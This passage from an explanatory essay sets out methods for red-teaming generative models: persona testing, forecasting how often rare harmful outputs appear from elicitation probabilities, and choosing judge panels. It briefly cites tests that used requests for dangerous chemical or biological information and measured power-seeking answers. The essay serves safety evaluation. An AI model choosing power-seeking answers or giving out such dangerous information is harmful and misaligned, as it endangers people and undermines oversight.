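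All the personas also come from one model and share its knowledge. If the model has never learned that a gesture is rude in some country, asking it to play someone from there will not help. A higher success rate also doesn't show that the personas found new kinds of harm, since they may just have been better at producing the old ones. A direct test would give real people and personas the same pairs of concepts, then count the problems that only one group mentioned.

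### How often will a rare output appear?

Some outputs are so rare that testers are unlikely to see them, even if they know what to look for. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to estimate how often such outputs will appear once many people use a model. Their method starts from the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given request produces a specified behaviour when the model answers it once. If $n$ requests have elicitation probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

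$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a behaviour, a test with 100 requests will reveal it about 1% of the time. With 90,000 requests, the behaviour is almost certain to appear.

In practice, elicitation probabilities vary enormously, and a few requests account for much of the risk. The more requests people make, the more likely it is that one of them is unusually effective. Jones and colleagues found that this growth is fairly regular if each probability is first converted to a score:

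$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The highest score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Something like this is expected mathematically, because the largest values in big random samples tend to follow one of a few standard patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues make forecasts by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extending it.

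Suppose that a tester tries 1,000 requests. The tenth-highest probability is 1 in 100 million, and the highest is 1 in 10,000. About one request in 100 is as effective as the tenth-highest, so that request stands for the worst of 100. The table extends the line through these two points. (The numbers are invented, and a real forecast would use all ten scores.)

| Number of requests | Probability for the worst request | Score |
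|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 | −1.53 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 | −0.83 |

The score rises by 0.69 with each tenfold increase in requests. The probabilities rise much less evenly, and a behaviour the tester would almost never have seen becomes routine for the worst request in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using automatically written requests for dangerous information about chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts that weren't within a factor of ten must have missed by a factor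 of thousands on average. These misses mostly involved tiny probabilities, so they made little difference to the absolute risk.

The method also worked when nobody was attacking the model. Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a cheerful medical or sales assistant, and forecast the highest chance, under any of them, that it would choose a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. This test is more like an innocent user happening to ask for an unlucky combination than an attack is, though multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in ordinary use.

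The probabilities are hard to measure for pictures. A chance of 1 in 100 million is too small to detect by repeating a request. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeating requests by choosing one exact sentence and calculating its probability from the probabilities the language model gives to each word. Drink-driving can appear in countless pictures, so a tester would have to generate many for each prompt and count how many show it. A smaller experiment with repeated text answers used at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, or at least a million in all. Three-quarters of its forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

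Such forecasts also assume that future requests will resemble the tested ones. That is reasonable for a stable group of users, but new combinations often appear when people start asking for something different, perhaps because of a film or joke that did not exist during testing.

### Someone has to recognise the harm

All these methods help testers decide what to try or estimate how often something will happen. None of them can identify a harmful output unless a person or program already has a way to recognise it. The studies had convenient ways to recognise harmful outputs.

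| Study | What varied | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and Wang | Changes to pictures and questions | An answer that did not match a reference answer |
| Arif and colleagues | Combinations of changes to images or text | A wrong label |
| Huang, Zeng and colleagues | The topic and content of questions | A wrong answer to a question that has a right one |
| Jones and colleagues | The number and wording of requests | A chosen answer, or a key word from it |

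Testers have no reference answer to compare with a picture of doctors with giraffes beside them. A program that checks for doctors and children would pass it, and nobody could forecast how often giraffes will appear without first thinking to count them. An automatic detector of harmful pictures would partly solve the problem, but the detectors in the TwoHamsters audit did much worse on pairs that were not in their training data.

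Testers could partly avoid the problem by defining the behaviour by people's reactions. They could ask whether at least one person on a panel finds something wrong with a picture, rather than whether it shows drink-driving. This requires no list of harms, and in principle testers could forecast it like any other behaviour. But having people look at many thousands of pictures would be expensive. The forecast would also cover only what that panel can recognise, so it would depend heavily on who was on it.

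### Which pairs, and which judges?

If testers followed Prediction 1, they would look at concepts that seldom overlap. That would hardly narrow the search, because almost no two kinds of object overlap. They could remove the most ordinary cases by leaving out pairs that have many familiar instances or often appear together in pictures, but a very long list would remain.

In Hampton's work on impossible objects, people often came up with new properties when the two concepts conflicted, which suggests a better filter. Testers could list ten properties for each of 1,000 concepts and have a language model look for conflicts among them. They would have to check 10,000 properties by hand instead of half a million pairs. The conflict between "makes people drunk" and "needs an alert driver" would flag the wine bottle and the car even if nobody had thought of them together. The filter would miss cases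 where nothing conflicts, such as the coach as fierce as a tiger, where the model took a comparison too literally.

No one has shown that such a filter works for generative models. A fair trial would use pairs with conflicts for half of the tests and randomly picked pairs for the other half, then have the same judges look at both sets without knowing which was which. Keeping some random pairs would be sensible in any case, because people find connections that researchers overlook, as they did with the edible catfish.

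The studies of people are more directly useful for choosing judges. Suppose that only 5% of viewers would notice a particular meaning in a picture. If $q$ is that share and the viewers are a random sample, the chance that at least one person on a panel of $k$ notices it is:

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If 5% of people would notice a problem, the chance that at least one panel member notices it is 14% for a panel of three, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. A larger panel helps less if its members are alike, since 60 engineers of the same age may all miss what one nurse would see at once. A majority vote would throw out the lone objection that the larger panel was meant to find. People often disagree about new combinations, so a lone objection is not necessarily a mistake.

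Judges should probably not all see the prompt. The tiger on the team's emblem looks odd only to someone who has read the sentence about the coach. But judges who know that the prompt was "a driver and a wine bottle" may be so busy checking for both that they miss what the scene means. Two groups, one with the prompt and one without, could catch both kinds of problem. Both groups should describe what they see in their own words before answering any fixed questions, because they would learn from the questions what to look for.

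Comparing testers' lists can also give a rough idea of how many problems everyone has missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. If one tester finds 20 problems, another finds 15 and five are on both lists, the same method gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. The two testers have found 30 different problems between them, so about 30 remain. The calculation assumes that the testers work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true. Testers with similar backgrounds will notice the same obvious problems, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.
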